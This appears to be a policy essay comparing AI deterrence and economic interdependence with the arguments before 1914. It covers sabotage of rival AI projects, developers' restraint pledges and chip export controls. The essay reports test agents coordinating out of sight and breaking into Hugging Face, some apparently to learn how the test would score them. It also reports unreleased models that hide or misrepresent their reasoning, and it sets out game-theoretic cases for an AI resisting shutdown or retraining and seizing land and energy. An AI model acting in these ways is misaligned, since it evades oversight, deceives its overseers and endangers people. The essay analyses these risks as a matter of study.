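Some arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) repeat Bloch's hope that the prospect of ruin would deter the people who might cause it. Some writers expect governments to hold back from seeking AI dominance because their rivals would wreck the attempt. The heads of leading AI companies promise never to build a system that humanity could not control. If they keep that promise, their interest in surviving might protect everyone else.

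### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, set out the argument about governments. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument has five steps:

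1. A state that built superintelligence first and controlled it could dominate all the others, for example by using it to locate their nuclear submarines. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival states therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and will not wait for it to finish.
3. They can disable it fairly easily.
4. The state that owns the project cannot protect it.
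5. Since every state knows this, none makes the attempt.

They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Rivals would begin by spying. They could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data, or hack the system so that its chips failed more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. If secret sabotage failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. No existing defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

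Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, but that governments have to maintain it. They want governments to tell each other how they would respond to a threatening project, put large data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from terrorists. They also want governments to allow inspections, so that a rival can distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. They intend the standoff to be temporary and to give states time to agree on ways of checking each other's work.

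### Why sabotage deters less than retaliation

A government whose AI project is sabotaged loses much less than one whose cities are destroyed in a nuclear war. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and would lose 10 if a rival wrecked its project. On average, it gains from pursuing dominance if the sabotage has more than a 9 per cent chance of failing. If a failed attempt at dominance instead led to nuclear war and a loss of 5,000, the government would need a 98 per cent chance of success to justify trying. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore requires very reliable sabotage. Secret attacks on a training run would also leave the data centres standing, so the government could try again.

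A rival can threaten a larger loss with missiles, but bombing a data centre in the United States or China would risk nuclear war. To show how far fear can push a government, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did not attack, and China went on to test its bomb.

Critics have also asked how a government would know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it might miss a real breakthrough or might attack because of a false alarm. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised similar doubts that year in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without perfect knowledge or clear red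 lines, and that the alternatives are worse. But nuclear deterrence tolerates some uncertainty only because the possible loss is so large, and losing an AI project would be a smaller loss.

Detection will probably get harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the higher rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years, and no satellite could spot the building. A trained system can run on far fewer chips than its training took, and its owner cannot prove to other states that every copy is gone, so a rival that attacks after training may achieve nothing.

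Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but they also recommend sabotage that looks like an ordinary technical fault. A developer who mistakes sabotage for a fault has no reason to feel deterred. Sabotage that corrupts data might also produce a system that works but behaves in ways its developer does not expect, which would increase the danger of losing control.

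MAIM also depends on governments being willing to attack a rival before it grows too strong. This reasoning, the basis of preventive war, made German leaders more willing to fight in 1914. Russia kept building railways even though Germany feared its growth. A government that expects sabotage may similarly hide its project or try to finish it sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a government to give up its project, though they warn that an openly announced American project to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

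### The developers' interest in survival

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes close to arguing that AI's destructive power would restrain developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a similar promise on the same day, 30 November. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

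Neither company claims that such promises are enough. Amodei wants legislation, and OpenAI wants limits that all the leading developers share. Quoting either promise as a forecast that developers will hold back would leave out that qualification, just as quoting Bloch's "impossible" alone would leave out his exception for a war that amounted to suicide.

Amodei's promise takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders conclude that AI cannot be safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Developers could sincerely want to survive and still be wrong about what is safe, and the most optimistic company's judgment would decide the matter for everyone. If five companies each considered building the same dangerous system, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance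 of mistakenly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would build it is 67 per cent.

A company that recognises the danger may also go ahead because it expects others to do so. Amodei writes that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic partly because they could reduce the overall risk below what it would be without the company. Suppose a careful developer in the lead brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a careless one brings 15 per cent. If somebody will build the technology anyway, the careful developer makes the world safer by competing, although the risk would be zero if everyone stopped. Grey reasoned similarly on 3 August 1914, when he compared fighting with neutrality and no longer with peace. This reasoning is sound only if the careful developer does not speed up the others, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

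Even a developer who would die in a disaster may accept too much risk. An executive might take a one-in-a-hundred chance of death in exchange for wealth, fame and a cure for cancer. If everyone else would die too, the same gamble would kill about 80 million people on average, most of whom never agreed to it. Less extreme disasters, such as an attack on a power grid, would mostly harm people outside the company.

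Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments will be no more careful than developers. They think officials in a race to build superintelligence might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, much as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communism. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from superintelligence nearly as precisely.

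The table applies the conditions for nuclear deterrence to both arguments and also covers whether anyone could trace the harm to its cause.

| Is the harm... | Sabotage by a rival | Losing control of one's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| visible beforehand | Partly: states know it is possible, but not what would provoke it | Partly: tests and small incidents give warning, but nobody has seen a disaster |
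| prompt | Perhaps: it could come at any point in training | Unknown: it could be sudden, or follow years of growing dependence on AI |
| near certain | No: the attack might fail or never come | No: experts disagree widely about the odds |
| traceable | Often not: secret sabotage resembles a fault | Not always: a system might copy itself elsewhere |
| felt by those who decide | Partly: they lose a project, not their cities | Yes in a global disaster, but mostly not in a smaller one |

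### Accidents that nobody decides on

Deterrence works by changing someone's decision to attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the test would score them.

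Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, so a threat of retaliation could only have made the company more careful when it set up the test. When a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm in 1983, a person still had to decide how to respond, but before an AI accident, the last human decision may be to start a test that looks much like hundreds of earlier ones. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong, a company that runs 2,000 of them has an 86 per cent chance of at least one serious accident.

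Courts could make developers bear more of the cost. In November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, arguing that weak safeguards had made it foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The prospect of damages should encourage companies to prevent accidents they would survive, but it adds no incentive to prevent a disaster that would leave no courts to award damages.

### Restraint and racing in 2026

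Developers now acknowledge the danger openly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed in July by 1,171 employees of AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, but they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone together.

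In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and the evaluators have since begun work. Dave Karpf reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf himself objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and that the industry should not police itself.

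The American government chose a mostly voluntary approach. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

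The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either side builds.

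Anthropic's own restraint had become more concrete by the end of November. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and protect it from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. These steps are better evidence of sincerity than an essay because delays cost money in a competitive market, but the delays are short.

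OpenAI has proposed a limit that every developer would observe. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing it partly on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they could better understand and monitor their models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes. Two models might predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. If one company cuts the passage into 130 pieces and the other into 160, the average errors are 0.77 and 0.63, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company. Measuring the error per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to use the same test and let outsiders check the results.

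Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding some of their most powerful models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies have models that are far stronger than those they sell and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it, which makes danger harder to see in advance. Employees disagree about whether the problem can be solved, and some want training to stop. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

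This is real restraint in selling models, but much less in building them. If the main danger is that a model will escape or speed up AI research, that danger exists as soon as the company uses the model internally. Developers might be slower to recognise the danger because, as Barnett suggests, a system that automates research looks less dangerous than one that can directly attack something, although it may later produce such a system.

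The pressure to keep building remains strong. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence but also call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the largest such sale ever. Investors who pay that price expect rapid growth, and some employees told Mills they fear executives will put profit before safety.

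The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The centre's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasted Anthropic's safety branding with what it called a reckless attempt to build such AI and consolidate power. The charge of racing is fair, since Amodei rejects a pause and thinks it important to stay ahead. But the statement leaves out the outside evaluators, and it was published before the delay to the next model became public.

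### The comparison with 1914

The leading AI developers acknowledge the danger, which has so far slowed them by weeks and made them more cautious about releases, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stopped building. Similarly, in 1914 the younger Moltke predicted the destruction of European civilisation but still pressed for preparations because he thought delay would help Russia. Amodei also accepts that the danger is real but opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states he does not trust might then build advanced AI first.

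The financial incentives for AI, however, are different. Before 1914, war was expensive and threatened the profits of peace, so bankers urged ministers not to fight. AI companies earn money from each more capable model long before anyone knows whether the technology is safe, and their investors would lose money if development paused. Angell told governments that they would gain nothing from conquest, but nobody can plausibly say the same about developing AI, which may cure diseases as well as enrich its owners.

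Developers also have more time than the generals had. Moltke worried about every hour of delay because the Russian army was mobilising, whereas Anthropic could postpone a training run by six weeks and remain one of the leaders. Senior scientists at competing companies have signed the same appeal for a way to slow down. The general staffs of 1914 never made a joint appeal like this. The American companies answer to one government that could impose the same limits on all of them, while the great powers had no authority above them.

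That advantage ends at the border, because American law cannot bind Chinese developers. How much this matters depends on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If a few months were enough, the United States could slow down by itself without falling behind. Eli Lifland expects safety to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he thinks Amodei wrongly implies that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, each country would have to trust the other to keep its promise for years, which the great powers could not manage in 1914.

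## Whether economic integration would keep the peace in a world of advanced AI

The United States and China might keep the peace without trusting each other if each needed what the other made. Some writers hope that trade would also restrain AI systems powerful enough to fight people. Evidence about countries can give that hope only limited support, because an AI system, unlike any country, might one day need no workers.

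### Taiwan's silicon shield

Advanced AI chips depend on companies in several countries. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. China supplies minerals such as gallium. Factories in Taiwan make about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI needs, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. DW, the German broadcaster, puts Taiwan's share of all chips at about 60 per cent.

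China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Many people think the island's chip factories protect it, an idea known as the silicon shield. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* divides the argument into two parts: China would not risk its own chip supply by invading, and the United States and other buyers might defend Taiwan to protect theirs.

American policy may be weakening both parts. Export controls already keep the best AI chips from China, so it has less to lose if production in Taiwan stops. Suppose China would lose chips worth 40 if it could otherwise buy every kind. If the controls already deny it chips worth 30, it would lose only another 10 by invading. China would still lose a lot, because it buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan. But the United States would lose more of the chips that matter for AI, and a Chinese government that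 feared falling behind might see that as an advantage.

The United States is also trying to depend less on Taiwan. In March 2025 TSMC announced a $100 billion investment in American factories. Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries* (2025) reported that this caused concern about Taiwan's security. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, but Taiwan has called a shift of that size impossible. ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion* notes that TSMC keeps its most advanced production in Taiwan, but still concludes that the shield is eroding and that Taiwan needs stronger defences.

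A commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) calls Taiwan's silicon shield a myth. Taiwan has been a major chip producer for two decades at most, whereas the United States has wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945. American support therefore does not depend on chips alone, though chips may have strengthened it.

### What China could gain by taking the factories

Some Americans have proposed destroying TSMC's factories if China invades. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States could keep China from inheriting the company without destroying its factories, because they rely on spare parts, software and chip designs that other countries could withhold. This resembles Angell's argument that conquest cannot pay, but it is stronger, because a chip factory is much harder to run without foreign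 help than an iron mine.

China's claim to Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry. A government that wants Taiwan for political reasons may attack even if it expects the chip factories to stop working, just as Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia without hoping to profit from the war.

China might also gain control of the factories without an invasion. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China puts pressure on Taiwan's air and sea traffic, cutting TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. China then offers to buy 51 per cent of the company and promises to protect traffic once the sale is complete. At the lower value, that stake would cost about $153 billion instead of $357 billion. China would acquire a working company under a contract, and the United States would have to decide whether to fire the first shot. The United States could still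 stop foreign suppliers from selling to TSMC, but that would also hurt American firms that buy TSMC's chips.

### Chips and minerals as leverage

Dependence on trade also makes weaponised interdependence possible. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, explain that a good is vulnerable to a cut-off if it is essential, has few substitutes, and comes from so few places that an adversary could interrupt the supply. Their examples include the nitrates that Germany lost to the British blockade, and computer chips since 1980.

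The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, announced a rule to close this gap in November.

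The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because the American government suspects that companies there pass chips on to China.

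The rule could hurt China badly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips (cited in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, The Straits Times, 2026). How much China loses will depend on enforcement. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that some members of Congress want to go further.

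China's leverage comes from minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium, which manufacturers refine for use in chips and military equipment, and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. The two countries have used their controls against each other several times:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States begins restricting advanced chips |
| December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
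| April and October 2025 | China restricts exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics |
| November 2025 | Under a trade truce, China suspends the gallium ban and its newer rare-earth controls for a year |
| 9 November 2026 | China extends the rare-earth suspension to 10 January 2027 |
| 19 November 2026 | The American rule on rented computing power takes effect |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends the suspension of the gallium ban |

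Chinese mineral controls helped persuade the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war. The controls were still causing shortages in October 2026, when Fulco reported in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that they had disrupted supplies to the Pentagon and private companies. The American and Chinese presidents had met the month before but made no progress on the problem.

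China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But China did not retaliate immediately. It had already extended the rare-earth truce while it negotiated a longer trade deal (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), and a week after the rule appeared it also left the gallium ban suspended.

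Mutual dependence probably contributed to this restraint, since both governments know how much another round of controls would hurt them. Other explanations are plausible. The Straits Times notes that Xi Jinping wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027 and prefers to deal with Trump directly. A Chinese scholar told the paper that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips goes further.

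The United States and China are also trying to escape the dependence that restrains them, as Germany did after the Berlin panic of 1911. The United States is building chip factories, and China is developing its own chips. Once either country can do without the other's supplies, it will have less reason to avoid a quarrel.

If leaders believe that whoever builds the most capable AI will dominate the others, they may accept a few years of lost trade to stop a rival from getting there first. A country cut off from chips may also expect to grow weaker every year, which is the usual motive for preventive war. The threat of economic loss therefore probably deters war better in disputes over tariffs than in a dispute over who will control advanced AI.

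### Why AI systems might choose to fight

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the right laws could make AI systems prefer trading with people to fighting them. Their argument concerns systems that have their own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough that they might escape human control but not powerful enough to be sure of winning a fight. Salib and Goldstein consider current systems too weak for the argument to apply, because their owners can switch them off. That may be changing, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have unreleased models that they struggle to control in tests.

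Under present law an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If it pursues the wrong goal, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable people in general, because governments would help the company. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either attack, by trying to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals, or leave the other alone. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The table shows what each side gets.

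| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. People face the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

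A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them, and the law left it with 1,500 and them with 3,500. The AI would then obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000. But the law works only if people can give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. Otherwise they would do better to leave it alone, and then it would attack. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to meet both conditions. People would also be tempted to repeal the law later, since it costs them money.

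### What contract rights would change

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to fight, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary trades. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, which it could use for its own goals.

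In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every such exchange, and the two sides can repeat it indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it from fraud or violence.

This result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, or valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. A 0.1 per cent chance that trade will end after each exchange has the same effect. Trade would have to grow in value to offset either.

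The two sides may still attack each other even when both would gain more from trade. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each will trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. With contract rights, peace therefore depends on how confident each side is that the other will trade. Laws could help by showing each side what to expect of the other, but a false alarm could still start a fight.

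In the model, the gain from an attack also stays at 5,000, however rich the two sides become. In reality, trade would create more for a victor to seize and give the AI more computing power to fight with. If the AI grew stronger every year, people might doubt that it would keep trading once it could win easily, and might attack while they still could. The same commitment problem made Russia's growth so alarming to Germany.

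Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In an experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries have had less religious conflict. The economist Saumitra Jha attributes this partly to Muslim merchants' advantages in Indian Ocean shipping, which Hindus could not easily copy. An AI that could copy what people do would have less reason to keep trading with them.

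### When seizure pays more than trade

Even an AI that does every job better than people might still gain from hiring them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own taxes would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays Betty, an accountant, $300 to do them. Betty has a comparative advantage in taxes, meaning that she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on them. An AI that is short of chips might similarly pay people to maintain its machines and save its computing power for more valuable work.

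But people also use resources that an AI might want. Suppose people make goods worth 10 to an AI, which trades them services that cost it 4 to provide. The AI gains 6, and people gain too. Suppose also that people use land and energy that the AI could turn into something worth 50. It could offer to buy some of these resources, but people would not sell what they need to survive. The table compares the AI's options, counting all the years it plans for.

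| What the AI does | Calculation | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 10 − 4 | 6 |
| Seizes the land and energy without resistance | 50 | 50 |
| Seizes them after a fight that costs it 20 | 50 − 20 | 30 |
| Does the same, but the fight destroys half their value | 25 − 20 | 5 |
| Attacks with a 20% risk of a defeat that costs it 200 | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 | 0 |
| Attacks with a 1% risk of that defeat | 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 200 | 47.5 |

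Comparative advantage explains why both sides gain from trade if each respects the other's property, but it does not give the stronger side a reason to do so. Salib and Goldstein accept this, writing that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI short of chips, since people do not need AI chips to live. But factories and data centres also use land and electricity, so an AI that wanted to expand might soon compete with people for both.

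Angell's premise that wealth loses its value when seized would still hold for bank deposits and shares, which would lose most of their value if an AI overthrew the people who owed the money. But land, sunlight, copper and power stations would stay valuable. Even the Germans in occupied France needed the inhabitants to keep working, but an AI that could run the factories itself would not need human workers.

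Angell's argument would hold as long as AI systems depended on people to make and repair their chips. An AI that seized every data centre today would soon run short of spare parts, because it could not operate TSMC's factories or the many firms that supply them. The argument would weaken as robots took over mining, manufacturing and repairs.

### Risk, institutions and many AI systems

The risk of defeat gives a moderately powerful AI a good reason to keep trading. In the table, trade is the better choice when that risk is 20 per cent, but not when it is 1 per cent. People could also make victory less valuable. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically destroy resources an AI wanted if it took over, similar to the proposal to blow up TSMC's factories. This could work in theory, since destroying half the value cuts the AI's gain from 30 to 5. But the system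 could go off by accident, or an AI might disable it first.

AI systems might also value courts and property law for dealing with each other. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, which makes sense if they are copies with the same goal. If there are many systems with different goals, they will need ways to settle their own disputes. An AI that robbed people would give other AI systems reason to fear being robbed next, and they might help stop it.

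AI systems might protect one another's property and still take what belongs to people. The Cherokee farmed, traded with their neighbours and won a case in the US Supreme Court in 1832, but the American government still expelled them from their land in 1838, while property law continued to protect its white citizens. The legal rights of weaker groups are safest when stronger groups would endanger their own rights by violating them. Whether AI systems would face that risk depends on how easily they could apply one set of rules to themselves and another to people.

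### Losing leverage without a fight

People could lose their bargaining power even if no AI attacked them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy goods and fight. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to serve them. Each step may seem sensible, because a company that automates saves money and one that refuses may lose customers to its rivals.

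Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, of which 80 comes from people's work. A general strike could cost it 80 per cent of its revenue, so it has to listen to workers. If taxes on AI companies later raise total revenue to 800 and workers still pay 80, the same strike would cost it only 10 per cent. The workers are no poorer, but they have lost most of their influence. Some governments that live on oil revenue already depend little on their citizens' taxes, and many of them allow their citizens little say in government.

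Voting could protect people for a while, since a government that no longer needs their taxes can still lose an election. People could also own shares in AI companies and live well without working. But both protections depend on officials, courts and police upholding the law. In March 1917 the Tsar fell because his soldiers joined the crowds, a danger that a government with automated police and soldiers would not face.

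Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many assume. If AI makes most goods very cheap, the remaining work that only people can do may take up a larger share of the economy, as happened with services when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. Comparative advantage could also keep people in work even after AI is better than them at everything. But workers' bargaining power depends on what their employer would lose if they stopped working, and a company that hires people only to save a little computing time would lose very little.
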